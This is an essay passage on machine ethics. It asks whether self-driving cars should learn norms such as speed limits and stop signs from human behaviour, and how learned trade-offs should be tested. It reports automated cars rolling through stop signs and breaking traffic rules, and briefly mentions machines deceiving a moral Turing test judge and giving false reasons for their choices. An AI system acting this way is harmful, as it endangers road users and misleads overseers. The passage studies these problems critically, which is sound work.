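Taebi still gives acceptance some weight. People have a right to know about the risks that others impose on them and to have some say in whether they bear them. They also know things about their own surroundings that an outside expert may miss. But if everyone had to consent, any one person could stop others from building roads or driving on them. Ethical analysis therefore has to take people's opinions into account without simply adopting them.

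### What the driver pays and what others lose

A further problem is that breaking a norm can harm other people, whereas acting on many other preferences mainly affects the person choosing. A traveller who prefers a scenic route bears the extra travel time, but a speed limit largely protects people other than the driver. A driver who breaks it saves time and bears only some of the consequences, such as the risk of a fine or a guilty conscience. The driver's choice therefore shows what the driver will give up to keep to the limit, but not what others lose when the driver breaks it.

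Suppose that each minute above the limit harms other people as much as 2 minutes of ordinary delay, mostly through added danger. This figure is invented, like the others in the example. Ten minutes of speeding then does them as much harm as 20 minutes of delay and saves the driver 6 minutes, worth 6v. If we simply add up gains and losses, speeding is justified only when 6v is more than 20, so v must be above about 3.3. A driver with a w of 0.82 compares 6v with 8.2 instead, and so is more likely than not to speed once v is above about 1.4. When v is between about 1.4 and 3.3, this driver will usually speed even though others lose more than the driver gains.

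| Situation | Gain to the driver | Cost to others | Share of trips with speeding | Justified by the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 6 | 20 | 10% | no |
| Late for an interview | 12 | 20 | 98% | no |
| Emergency, open road | 30 | 20 | almost 100% | yes |
| Emergency, congested road | 5 | 20 | 4% | no |

The learned weight does well in both emergencies, the cases that motivated the research. It does worst on the trip to the interview, and trips like that are much more common. A company that tested its car only in emergencies would conclude that the car had learned the trade-off well.

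More data from the same driver would not reveal the problem. If a minute of speeding did 20 units of harm to others instead of 2, a driver who didn't know or didn't care would drive the same way. The choices of a driver who weighed everyone's interests equally and judged the danger correctly would reveal the true harm, but an observer can't identify such a driver without other information about that harm. Schwarting and colleagues could estimate how much merging drivers cared about each other only because they also had a model of the other driver's reward.

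Most drivers also cross roads on foot, where other people's speeding endangers them, but slowing down themselves does little to reduce that danger. A driver who slows down is in the same position as a contributor in the public-goods game.

Adding up gains and losses is also a disputable ethical choice. A pedestrian may feel that someone else's job interview can never make up for a risk to their own life, whatever the total. Keeling and a co-author argue in *A Matter of Principle* that people who build AI systems need to justify how the systems operate to those they affect. A risk taken in an emergency is easier to justify to the pedestrian than one taken for an interview, because the pedestrian might one day be the injured passenger.

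### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll slowly through all-way stops, as many human drivers do. Tesla ended the practice with a recall of 53,822 vehicles with the "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) Beta feature, described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A car could pass the stop sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) only if the driver had enabled the function, the car had a clear view and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise the car would stop completely.

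Tesla met twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, in January 2022, and then decided to disable the function. The company knew of no collisions or injuries that the function had caused. Even so, it called the function a safety defect in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, because entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

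Engineers seem to have programmed this behaviour. Tesla wrote that the function was "designed" to let the car through, and it had an on-off setting and a fixed list of conditions. The recall report doesn't discuss training, so we can't rule out that engineers took the 5.6 mph from recordings of drivers. Either way, the company copied a common practice rather than building a program that learned it.

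A case closer to learning came in 2023, when Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's driving software. According to InsideEVs, Musk said that the previous version had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written control code and that the new one had almost none. At one junction, the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

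The 0.5% is a company's own figure, and it depends heavily on what counts as stopping. If it is right, three methods would describe these drivers accurately but fail to learn that cars should stop. Under the maximum-entropy formula with the rationality parameter at 1, a program that learned from the drivers would score rolling 5.3 points above stopping, since 199 drivers roll for each one who stops. Scobee and Sastry's search for prohibitions could never find the rule, because nearly every demonstration breaks it. Wu and Lin's ethics shaping would even penalize a car for stopping, because it treats anything that people almost never do as probably wrong.

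This doesn't prove that rolling through a stop sign is wrong. It may endanger nobody at an empty junction with a clear view, and Tesla set conditions meant to limit the function to such places. The danger is mainly to cyclists the cameras miss. Whether the function was acceptable depends on how often that happens and how much harm results, and we can't learn either from the number of human drivers who roll through stop signs. The recall doesn't settle whether the function was acceptable either, because a regulator can be too strict or too lenient.

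Automated cars have continued to break traffic rules since then. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles under pressure from NHTSA, for faults that included not stopping completely at stop signs and not always following speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) describes similar violations in the first days of Tesla's driverless taxi service, when about a dozen cars operated with a human observer in the front seat. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas. According to Xinhua's *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas*, it was reviewing 58 reports of cars running red lights, changing lanes into oncoming traffic and breaking other rules, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

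These cases are weaker evidence about learning from people. Few drivers go the wrong way on purpose, and some owners complained that the system failed to recognize traffic signals, so at least some of the violations were probably errors of perception. Better perception would help a car that runs a red light because it misread the signal, but a car that rolls through a stop sign because people do has to be designed to depart from its data.

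### Choosing better demonstrators

The obvious remedy is to learn only from good drivers, which Tesla seems to be aiming for. Tesla's *Article 39*, a regulatory document on the current system, describes a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans".

This can work well, but somebody has to decide which driving is of high quality. In the shared car, the careful driver has a w of 2, which happens to equal the harm that a minute of speeding does to others. A machine that copied this driver would keep to the limit on the way to the interview and speed in the open-road emergency, which are the right choices according to the table. But nothing in the driving record shows that the careful driver is the one to copy. A designer who knew that the harm was 2 could pick out this driver, but could also set the weight to 2 directly and skip the demonstrations.

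Kim and colleagues make a similar point about a robot wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did. If it had learned on a crowded New York street, they suggest, it might have become a "demon wheelchair" that jostled its way through. By choosing where to train it, the researchers partly decided which behavior was acceptable.

Good demonstrators are also hard to recognize. Many biases are unconscious, so people who sincerely want to act fairly may still favour their own group or fail to notice wrongdoing that benefits them. Kim and colleagues argue that it would be circular to use a learning system to produce the principles needed to judge its training data.

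A defender of learning could fairly reply that designers often recognize good driving without being able to put numbers on it. Designers can also use crash records to choose which drivers to learn from, and these records give at least some information about harm to other people. But a designer who does this is relying on the principle that drivers should avoid hurting people, which did not come from watching them drive.

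### Asking people instead of watching them

People often disapprove of things they do themselves, so a machine might do better to learn from their considered judgements than from their behaviour. Such judgements are clearly useful for learning norms, because the person judging a violation need not gain anything from it. The viewers in *The Reasonable Crowd*, for example, had no stake in excusing the car.

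Susan and Michael Anderson built a system called GenEth on this idea. It infers general principles from professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases. They followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science. But irrelevant details can sway moral judgements, which weakens the analogy. Kim and colleagues mention outcome bias, where people judge the same behaviour more harshly if they dislike how it turned out. A machine that learned from such judgements might classify a rolling stop as acceptable when nobody was hurt and unacceptable when a cyclist was, even though the driver took the same risk both times. In the 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues cite evidence that professional ethicists are as vulnerable to biases and irrelevant factors as everyone else.

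The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, collected judgements on a far larger scale. It asked visitors what a driverless car should do in various dilemmas, and by 2018 it had gathered over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. The dispute that followed was largely about how such answers may be used. One group used them to model how people reach moral decisions, and was careful not to claim that machines should decide the same way. Another, led by Ritesh Noothigattu, who later worked on the Pac-Man study, proposed a system that would choose for the car by a form of voting.

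That system uses the Borda count, in which voters rank the options, higher-ranked options earn more points, and the option with the most points wins. Kim and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as two premises, that people collectively gave an option the most points and that the option with the most points is the right thing to do. They grant that the conclusion follows, and that the second premise at least links the votes to an ethical idea, the greatest total benefit. But they doubt that premise, pointing out that Pennsylvania's legislators voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote. They also object that a system that aims only to maximize benefit leaves out fairness and individual rights.

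Votes can fail even as a measure of total benefit, because they show which option people prefer but not how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose a town votes on whether cars may speed on one street. Ninety drivers would each gain 1 and ten residents would each lose 15. Speeding wins 90 to 10, even though the drivers would gain 90 in total and the residents would lose 150. With only two options, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote.

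The best argument for voting concerns who has the right to decide. A car needs some policy, people disagree about which, and a vote gives everyone a say in a choice that a company's engineers would otherwise make alone. A vote can make the decision legitimate only if the voters include the people who bear the risk, and even then the decision may be wrong. Visitors to a website choose whether to take part, so they may not include everyone at risk. Keeling and the co-author also look to fair processes, but want them to produce principles for AI systems to follow, which people can debate before anyone applies them to a case.

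### Agreement as evidence

Wide agreement that a practice is acceptable can be evidence that it is, though not proof. If nearly everyone, including pedestrians, nurses and the police, thinks that a driver may speed to save a life, it would be surprising if they had all overlooked a decisive objection.

The strength of the evidence depends on how people came to agree. We can use Taebi's list of problems to check whether people knew the risks, whether those who bear the risks also agreed, and whether they could have refused. Agreement about the emergency probably passes these checks. Agreement about stop signs, measured by the 99.5% of drivers who roll through them, fails the second check because only drivers were counted, and they are the ones who save time. Counting a million more drivers would add almost no evidence, since they all have the same reason to roll through.

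Taebi proposes combining opinions with ethical reasoning through "wide reflective equilibrium", a method that John Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels developed. People using it compare their judgements about particular situations with general principles and broader moral theories. When these conflict, they revise whichever seems least secure, and repeat this until all three fit together.

For instance, someone might begin with the judgement that rolling through an empty junction is fine and the principle that nobody should endanger others for a trivial gain. The two seem compatible until the person learns that drivers sometimes miss cyclists at junctions that look empty. The person could then give up the judgement, or keep it only for junctions with a very clear view. In this process, what people accept is a starting point that can change. A learned weight could also serve as a starting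 point, but IRL by itself has no step for revising the weight in response to a reason.

The method is not guaranteed to reach an end point. Two careful people may settle on different answers, and a designer would still have to choose between them.

### Counting everyone's preferences

Stuart Russell, who helped to found IRL, has proposed that machines learn what people want from their behaviour without imitating it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues summarize his aim as machines that satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. Such a machine might learn from a thief's behaviour that the thief wants money, but it wouldn't steal, because it would also count the shopkeeper's wish to keep the goods.

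This is the most direct way to account for harm to others. If the machine also observes pedestrians, it might find that they wait longer or walk further to avoid fast traffic, and estimate from this how bad a minute of speeding is for them. It could then compare 6v with 20 instead of 8.2, and would keep to the limit on the way to the interview even though the driver it learned from would have sped.

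The estimate would be difficult to make. A child may not understand the danger, and someone who has to cross a fast road to get to work has no alternative, so their crossing doesn't show how much the danger matters to them. All the problems of inferring a driver's w from choices and putting different people's weights on one scale also apply to pedestrians.

Even with perfect estimates, the proposal involves ethical decisions that nobody can learn from behaviour. It assumes that satisfying preferences is what matters and that a large gain for one person can outweigh a small loss for another. It also needs a rule for preferences that seem to deserve no weight, such as a driver's enjoyment of frightening cyclists. These assumptions may be right, but the machine's designers have to argue for them.

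### Principles first, facts second

Arnold and colleagues suggested using explicit ethical rules to constrain what a machine learns through IRL. Kim and colleagues agree with the general approach but ask what the machine would still be learning under those rules. If it learns norms, it is again deriving an "ought" from an "is". They therefore let it learn only facts and take all the principles from ethical theory.

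In their scheme, every decision takes the form of an action plan: if certain reasons apply, do a certain thing. Each principle then yields a test, a statement about the world that has to be true if the plan is to be ethical. Observation, including machine learning, is used only to find out whether the statement is true. They use three principles:

- **Generalization.** The agent must be able to believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way.
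- **Utility.** The plan must produce at least as much total benefit as any alternative that satisfies the other two principles.
- **Autonomy.** The plan must not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent.

One of their examples is an ambulance that uses its siren whenever this would get it to its destination sooner, even when there is no emergency. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might start ignoring sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. Whether drivers would react this way is a factual question that a survey or a learning system could help answer. If they would, the plan is unethical.

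Whether the speeding driver's plan is acceptable also depends on its reasons. "Speed when it saves time and nobody will catch me" probably fails the generalization test, because if everyone did this, the police would install more cameras. "Speed when a life depends on it" probably passes, since such emergencies are rare. The utility test then compares the gain from speeding (6v) with the loss to others (20), which again gives a threshold of about 3.3. The principle determines which amounts to compare, and their values have to come from traffic research.

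What people do can still affect what is right, because it changes the facts. Kim and colleagues note that drivers in some places consider it wrong to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap. In others it can be acceptable, because drivers on the main road expect it and make room. The same principle of avoiding harm can therefore permit pulling out in one city and forbid it in another. A learned norm weight also helps predict what other drivers will do. A car that stops completely where everyone else rolls through might need to allow for a driver close behind who doesn't expect it to stop.

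One weakness of the scheme is that the autonomy test checks only whether two plans could possibly both succeed. In another of the paper's examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car that has a second car close behind it. Braking passes the test because the second driver might avoid a crash, "even if this is improbable". Speeding past a school would pass for the same reason, since it is possible that no child steps into the road. Nearly all the harm in ordinary speeding is risk, so whether it is acceptable depends almost entirely on the utility principle.

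The outcome of the generalization test also depends on how someone words the plan. "Speed when it saves time" might pass where "speed when nobody will catch me" fails, although both could describe the same trip. People can misstate their reasons, but a machine's designers can at least write the reasons down for others to inspect.

Kim and colleagues don't try to prove that their principles are the right ones, and they mention that one could maximize the outcome for whoever ends up worst off instead of the total. People who disagree about weights may well disagree about principles too. Kim and colleagues also work out their examples by hand, and their approach requires the part of the system that makes ethical decisions to consist of rules, which brings back the difficulty of covering every case.

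This scheme needs the cost of 2 per speeding minute just as IRL needs w, and that cost may be just as hard to estimate, especially for rare accidents on particular streets. But better crash data could correct an error in it, while more recordings of the driver would only make the 0.82 more precise.

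## How should a learned trade-off be tested before a machine acts on it?

Researchers usually score norm-learning agents on how often they break norms, how much reward they collect and how closely they match the demonstrations. Glazier and colleagues measured closeness to the demonstrations with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. Measured in bits, it ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for behaviour with no overlap.

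### What the usual scores reward

Suppose a company scores three cars on ordinary trips against the driver who speeds on 10% of them:

| Car | Ordinary trips with speeding | JS divergence from the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the driver | 10% | 0 |
| Speeds twice as often | 20% | 0.014 |
| Never speeds on ordinary trips | 0% | 0.052 |

The copy gets a perfect score, although each of its speeding trips harms other people more than it benefits the driver, under the earlier invented harm figure of 2 per speeding minute. The car that speeds twice as often as the driver also scores higher than the one that keeps to the limit. If the driver's speeding consists of lapses, a car scores higher for having the same lapses at the same rate.

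A low divergence on trips that the learner has not seen is still useful because it shows that the learner has modeled the driver accurately, though it can't show that the driver is a good example to follow.

Counting violations has the opposite fault, because a car that never exceeds the speed limit gets a perfect score of zero even when a bleeding passenger needs to get to a hospital quickly.

Total reward accounts for both the goal and the norm, but someone has to set the penalty for a violation. In the grid experiments, the researchers set it at 50. Nobody knows the right figure for real driving, and a tester who uses the learned weight is assuming the trade-off that the test is supposed to check. On the trip to the job interview, speeding gains 12 points before any penalty. It scores 3.8 points higher than the lawful trip with the learned penalty of 8.2, but 8 points lower with a penalty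 of 20 for the harm to others.

### Asking people about exceptions

A tester can also describe an exception to people and ask whether it is acceptable. Their answers can reveal cases the designer overlooked and groups that disagree, but their approval would not justify the exception.

Some of the researchers behind MESC-IRL took part in such a study. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people when someone may cut in line. They recruited 407 participants online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a single bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one scenario, a customer eating soup drops his spoon and wants to ask the cashier for another without queuing again. Participants answered yes or no to whether cutting was acceptable, and rated how much better or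 worse off the cutter and the people waiting would be. They also rated what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line.

Approval of cutting in line varied by degrees. If people followed the rule "never cut", they would have rejected every case. If they allowed cutting only for those who don't want the line's main service, such as buying food, they would have agreed almost unanimously on each scenario. The chart of results, apparently in order of approval, starts with people who have urgent needs: a diabetic who needs sugar, someone whose flight leaves in 20 minutes and someone about to vomit. It ends with people who just want a sandwich, have a flight in three hours or need the bathroom.

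The rating about everyone cutting in line had the strongest link to approval. The cutter's own benefit had no detectable effect, and Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally considered only the burden on others. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the urgent cases at the top of the chart. The test seems to have compared people who read the same scenario. If so, it could show that those who saw a larger benefit to the diabetic were no more likely to approve, but not that the diabetic's need made no difference. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which compares language models with human moral judgements, describes a design better suited to this question. In that study, 403 people judged line-cutting in scenarios that deliberately varied how long the cutter would delay the line and how badly off the cutter would be if refused.

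Participants also judged cutting in line at the airport differently from cutting at the deli or in the bathroom line, even after Awad and colleagues selected the same number of reasons for each place. The reasons themselves varied by place, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a tester should not assume that people who accept an exception on a motorway will also accept it on a residential street.

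### Can a program predict these judgements?

Awad and colleagues also built a model that a machine could use, called a SEP-net (for "scenario, evaluation, preference"). It extends an existing way of writing conditional preferences, such as "red wine rather than white if there is meat". A SEP-net takes the facts of the scenario, estimates how the people involved would fare, and then gives a verdict. It can also go straight from the facts to the verdict. The researchers use this direct route to represent quick judgements that follow a rule without weighing anything.

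The journal version, by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), states that the model outperforms its competitors. The results in a later summary, by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), show a tie for first place:

| Method | Judgements predicted correctly | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Best SEP-net | 78.7% | 22 ms |
| XGBoost (combines many decision trees) | 78.7% | 109 ms |
| Random forest (also combines decision trees) | 76.5% | 303 ms |
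| Support vector machine | 71.2% | 6,157 ms |

The SEP-net's main advantage is that a person can see which considerations lead to its verdict. Its accuracy is harder to interpret because some of its errors reflect disagreement among people. If 60% of people accept an exception, a program that knows only the scenario can predict at most 60% of their answers correctly. A test should therefore check whether the machine predicts the share of people who approve. The best SEP-net also relies on tables of earlier answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle exceptions unlike those in the study.

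Awad and colleagues describe their work as descriptive ethics, meaning that it concerns what people think is right.

### "What if everyone did that?"

The link between approval and everyone cutting in line fits earlier experiments on universalization, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied universalization using "threshold problems", in which an action is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

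In the main story, 20 people are fishing at a lake when a more powerful hook becomes available. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others have no interest in it, and in the other they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. John's action is equally harmless in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second.

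Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of an unwritten rule. To check, Levine and colleagues kept the restraint the same and changed only the danger to the fish. When any number of people could use the hook safely, 93% approved of John using it, compared with 51% when too many users would wipe out the fish.

They express the idea as a formula (with two symbols renamed here):

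P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (U(0) − U(n)) + b))

U(0) is how well things go if nobody acts, and U(n) is how well they go if all n people who want to act do so. The number k sets how strongly the difference between them affects the judgement, and b is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. The judgement depends on how many people *want* to act, so it is fine to be a dentist even though society would collapse if everyone became one.

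In another experiment, John runs tour boats, so he would lose nothing if the fish died out. Participants still objected more when many fishermen wanted to do the same thing as him, which suggests that they cared about everyone who used the lake. According to MIT News, children as young as 4 can reason this way.

But most participants gave the same answer however many fishermen were interested in the story. 55% accepted John's action every time, and 18% rejected it every time. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where the fish came under threat. An approval rate of 60% can therefore come from people who use quite different standards.

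The question is unusually practical for machines because a company that installs a learned trade-off in every car it sells really does let "everyone" do it, whereas John is one man with one hook. Suppose pedestrians on a street can cope with a few speeding cars a day but stop crossing when there are many. One hurried driver does little harm, but a fleet that copies that driver could make the street unusable. A tester should therefore ask people about the whole fleet as well as the single trip.

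### Could a machine pass for a moral person?

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (Allen, Varner and Zinser, 2000) discusses a version limited to moral questions. This version is attractive because people who disagree about ethical theory can still run it. The judge can also ask for reasons, which a comparison of driving records leaves out.

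Allen and colleagues saw problems with the test. A judge might recognize the machine because it behaves better than the person. They therefore considered a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if the judge does not pick it more often than the person. This fixes the first problem, but the standard may still be too low, since we may want machines to behave better than people.

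Arnold and Scheutz (2016) reject the approach altogether in *Against the Moral Turing Test*. A machine can pass by deceiving the judge or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning, and it can pass while doing worse than it could. A driverless car that can see in every direction should perhaps not get credit for matching a distracted driver. Arnold and Scheutz instead propose verification, in which the machine is designed so that people can inspect how it reasons and rely on that to predict what it will do.

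Imitation is the wrong target. An exact copy of the speeding driver would pass because no judge could tell its record from the driver's. A judge could identify the car that refuses to speed to the interview, since this driver would nearly always speed in that situation.

### Testing against a stated standard

If copying people is not enough, a designer can define good behaviour and measure the machine against that definition. Li and Okhrin (2025) did this in *Learning to Drive Ethically* with a simulated driving agent called EthicAR. The designers define a cost for putting people at risk, rather than having the agent learn its ethics from drivers. The agent then learns to drive well while keeping that cost below a limit, as in the constrained MDP described earlier.

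The risk to a person from each possible collision is the collision's probability times the estimated harm to that person. The harm depends on how much the crash would change the person's speed, which in turn depends on the masses involved. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a speed change of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. The cost function then adds the average risk, the average difference in risk between people, and the worst harm that could happen to anyone, each multiplied by a weight the designers chose.

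These ingredients sound reasonable, but combining them can favor a worse outcome. Suppose two people face risks of 0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.2 and the difference is 0.2. If the car raises the first person's risk to 0.3, the average becomes 0.3 and the difference disappears. With equal weights on the two and no change in the worst harm, the cost falls from 0.4 to 0.3, although one person is worse off and nobody is better off. A stated standard needs testing too, but because it is written down, anyone can find such a case by hand.

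Li and Okhrin trained the agent in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. They compared it with a "selfish" version that counts only the risk to its own car, and a standard agent with no risk cost. The standard agent's average risk was 0.398 for others and 0.082 for its own car. These are the results for EthicAR under three cost limits:

| Cost limit | Risk to others, selfish | Risk to others, ethical | Risk to own car, selfish | Risk to own car, ethical |
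|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.031 |

The selfish and ethical versions were both far safer for other people than the standard agent. The selfish version gave no weight to others' safety, yet it achieved between 78% and 93% of the ethical version's reduction in risk to them, probably because avoiding crashes to protect the car also avoids hitting people. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others makes the agent's own car safer than selfishness does, but at the loosest limit the selfish version's car was safer.

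The test also measures risk with the same formula the agent trained on, so it shows that the agent learned what the designers asked for but could not reveal a mistake in the formula. More independent evidence comes from near misses. Li and Okhrin looked for moments when a collision was less than two seconds away and the risk to others was above 0.25. EthicAR, the ethical version, had only three isolated cases, while the standard agent had the most. In one scenario, the standard agent squeezed past a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist.

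The law can also supply a standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a statement of safety principles that aims to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This differs from matching the average driver. If nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, a tester can still ask whether a careful driver would have stopped. The Act also treats a vehicle as travelling legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, so it does not demand a perfect record. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

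The "careful and competent driver" standard does not settle whether someone may speed to get an injured passenger to hospital. British law exempts police, fire and ambulance vehicles from speed limits on urgent calls, but not a private car carrying an injured passenger. A careful and competent driver might keep to the limit and call an ambulance, or might speed on an empty road. Someone has to decide which of these such a driver would do before anyone can use the standard to test a learned exception.

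### Inspecting the learned reward

Behavioural tests cover only the situations the tester thinks of. If the machine has an explicit reward function, the tester can examine it directly.

Very different reward values can produce the same behaviour, so comparing two rewards number by number doesn't work. EPIC (Gleave and colleagues, 2020) removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, then measures how closely the resulting rewards correlate. STARC (Skalse and colleagues, 2023) is a family of measures that also removes such differences and puts both rewards on a common scale. Its distances give upper and lower limits on the most an agent could lose by following one reward when the other is correct.

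In a simplified version, each reward in the speeding example is a pair of weights, one for an ordinary minute and one for a minute above the limit, scaled to length 1. After scaling, the distance from (1, 2) is 0.42 for (1, 0.82) and 0.04 for (1, 1.8). If 2 is the right weight, a car with a w of 1.8 is therefore much closer to it than a car with a w of 0.82.

But the tester had to supply the 2. The distance between two rewards can show that two training runs learned the same trade-off, or that hurried and careful drivers have different ones. It can't show that a learned reward is acceptable unless someone already has an acceptable reward to compare it with.

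Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask how few questions a person needs to check a machine's values. They prove that in some settings a fixed number of questions can cover infinitely many environments. In the speeding example, suppose the designer decides that w must lie between 2 and 3. The tester asks whether the car would speed for 10 minutes to save 6 when a minute is worth 3.3, and again when it is worth 5. A car that answers "no" and then "yes" must have a w between 1.98 and 3, which also determines its choices on most other roads.

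Two questions are enough to test the trade-off only because the car adds up two known quantities with fixed weights and always takes the better option. A neural network making the decision could give the same two answers and still do something quite different outside a school.

If a system's reward can't be read directly, a tester can use IRL to infer it from the system's behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz and colleagues did this with language models trained to write less toxic text. The rewards they recovered predicted many human preferences about toxicity, but more than one reward could explain a model's behaviour, as with human drivers. A machine is still easier to test than a person, because a tester can put it through the same emergency a thousand times.

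### A worked test for the speeding agent

One test can combine these methods, as in this illustration, which uses the same invented numbers as before. The driver's record was compatible with a w of 0.82 or 1.8, depending on what the observer assumed about the driver's mistakes. Few people could say whether 0.82 is a reasonable norm weight, so the first step is to express it as something they can judge.

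On the usual road, the car starts to speed once v passes 10w/6. With a w of 0.82, that happens when a minute is worth about 1.4 times as much as on an ordinary trip, and with a w of 1.8, when it is worth 3 times as much. The gain exceeds the assumed harm to others only above about 3.3. The useful test cases lie between these values:

| Trip | Value of a minute | Car with w = 0.82 | Car with w = 1.8 | Gain exceeds harm to others? |
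|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly shopping | 1 | keeps to the limit | keeps to the limit | no |
| Late for an interview | 2 | speeds | keeps to the limit | no |
| About to miss the last flight to a sister's wedding | 3.2 | speeds | speeds | no |
| Passenger is bleeding badly | 5 | speeds | speeds | yes |

Most people would think first of the shopping trip and the bleeding passenger, but those examples don't show any difference between the two cars. The interview example does, and the wedding example shows a fault that both cars share.

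The values in the second column need checking, because people don't naturally assign a number such as 3.2 to a wedding. Levine and colleagues faced a similar problem and had a separate group rate how good or bad each outcome would be. Here, one group could say how many minutes of ordinary delay they would accept to avoid a minute's delay on each trip, and another could judge whether speeding is acceptable. Each description should also state the danger to people outside the car, since the line-cutting study suggests that people pay close attention to burdens on others.

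The judges should include people who walk, cycle or live along the road, and the tester should report their answers separately from the drivers'. Suppose 70% of drivers and 30% of residents accept speeding to the interview. A survey of 900 drivers and 100 residents would show 66% approval overall, even though most residents object. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error for each is roughly 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap this large.

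If most people in both groups accept speeding for the bleeding passenger but not for the interview, the acceptable range for w is 1.2 to 3. The car with a weight of 0.82 fails and the one with 1.8 passes. If they also reject speeding for the wedding, w must be above 1.92 and both cars fail. The company could then raise the weight, but it would be acting on these judgements instead of the driver's record. The answers can show which reasons for speeding people accept and whether those at risk accept different ones. They can't show that everyone has understood the danger, so the tester should also compare the harm figure with crash data.

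Participants should then consider the effect across the whole fleet. Each time a car speeds to an interview, the net loss is equivalent to 8 minutes of delay. If 100,000 cars each make one such trip a month, the loss comes to about 13,000 hours a month. This total is only as accurate as the estimates of harm and of how often people are late, but it shows how a loss that looks small on a single trip adds up.

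Some norms should never give way, and a weighted sum is a poor way to guarantee that. Suppose speeding past a school for one minute carries a penalty of 100 and saves half a minute. The car will speed whenever it values a minute at more than 200, which could happen if it misjudges urgency. The tester should therefore give the car unrealistically high urgencies and check whether the norm holds. Even if 1,000 runs produce no violations, the true violation rate could be up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For stronger assurance, the designer needs to put the prohibition outside the sum, so that no urgency can outweigh it, and inspect the code that enforces it. Neither the tests nor this design can establish that the list of absolute prohibitions is right, or that the car will recognize a school.

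The next test uses unfamiliar situations. Awad and colleagues give the example of a park that bans vehicles. Read literally, the rule keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs but may let in drones. They point out that machines trained on examples also make mistakes when an exception looks nothing like the training data. For the speeding car, the tester could use the emergency on the congested road, a test that both cars in the table would pass. Another case is a passenger who claims an emergency every morning to get to work faster. If the car believes the passenger, its norm weight hardly matters. Passing such tests makes the learned trade-off more credible, but the tester can include only situations that someone has thought of.

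Finally, the car should have to report which norm it violated and for what purpose. According to *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), responsible agents must respect norms, yet deviate when following them blindly would lead to worse outcomes, and the possibility of deviating is part of what makes norms powerful. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, examine how agents can justify both compliance and violation, and contrast this with the common practice of making forbidden actions unavailable. A useful report might state that the car exceeded the speed limit for 10 minutes, expecting to save 6, because a passenger was bleeding.

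The report may be false, since a program can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice. The tester can check by rerunning the trip without the bleeding passenger. If the car still speeds, the emergency was not the reason. If it slows down, the emergency made a difference, although that doesn't show it was a good enough reason to speed.

Such reports remain useful once the car is on the road. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring behaviour separately from assessing the kind of disobedience, and choosing the response to suit the kind. In their scheme, a violation can lead to a sanction and also count as a signal that the rule needs reform, while violations by trolls lead only to sanctions. A car that speeds because it missed a sign needs better cameras, while one that speeds to reach an interview needs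 to give the speed limit a higher weight. If cars repeatedly break the same limit to reach the same hospital, the authorities may need to review the road, the ambulance service or the limit.
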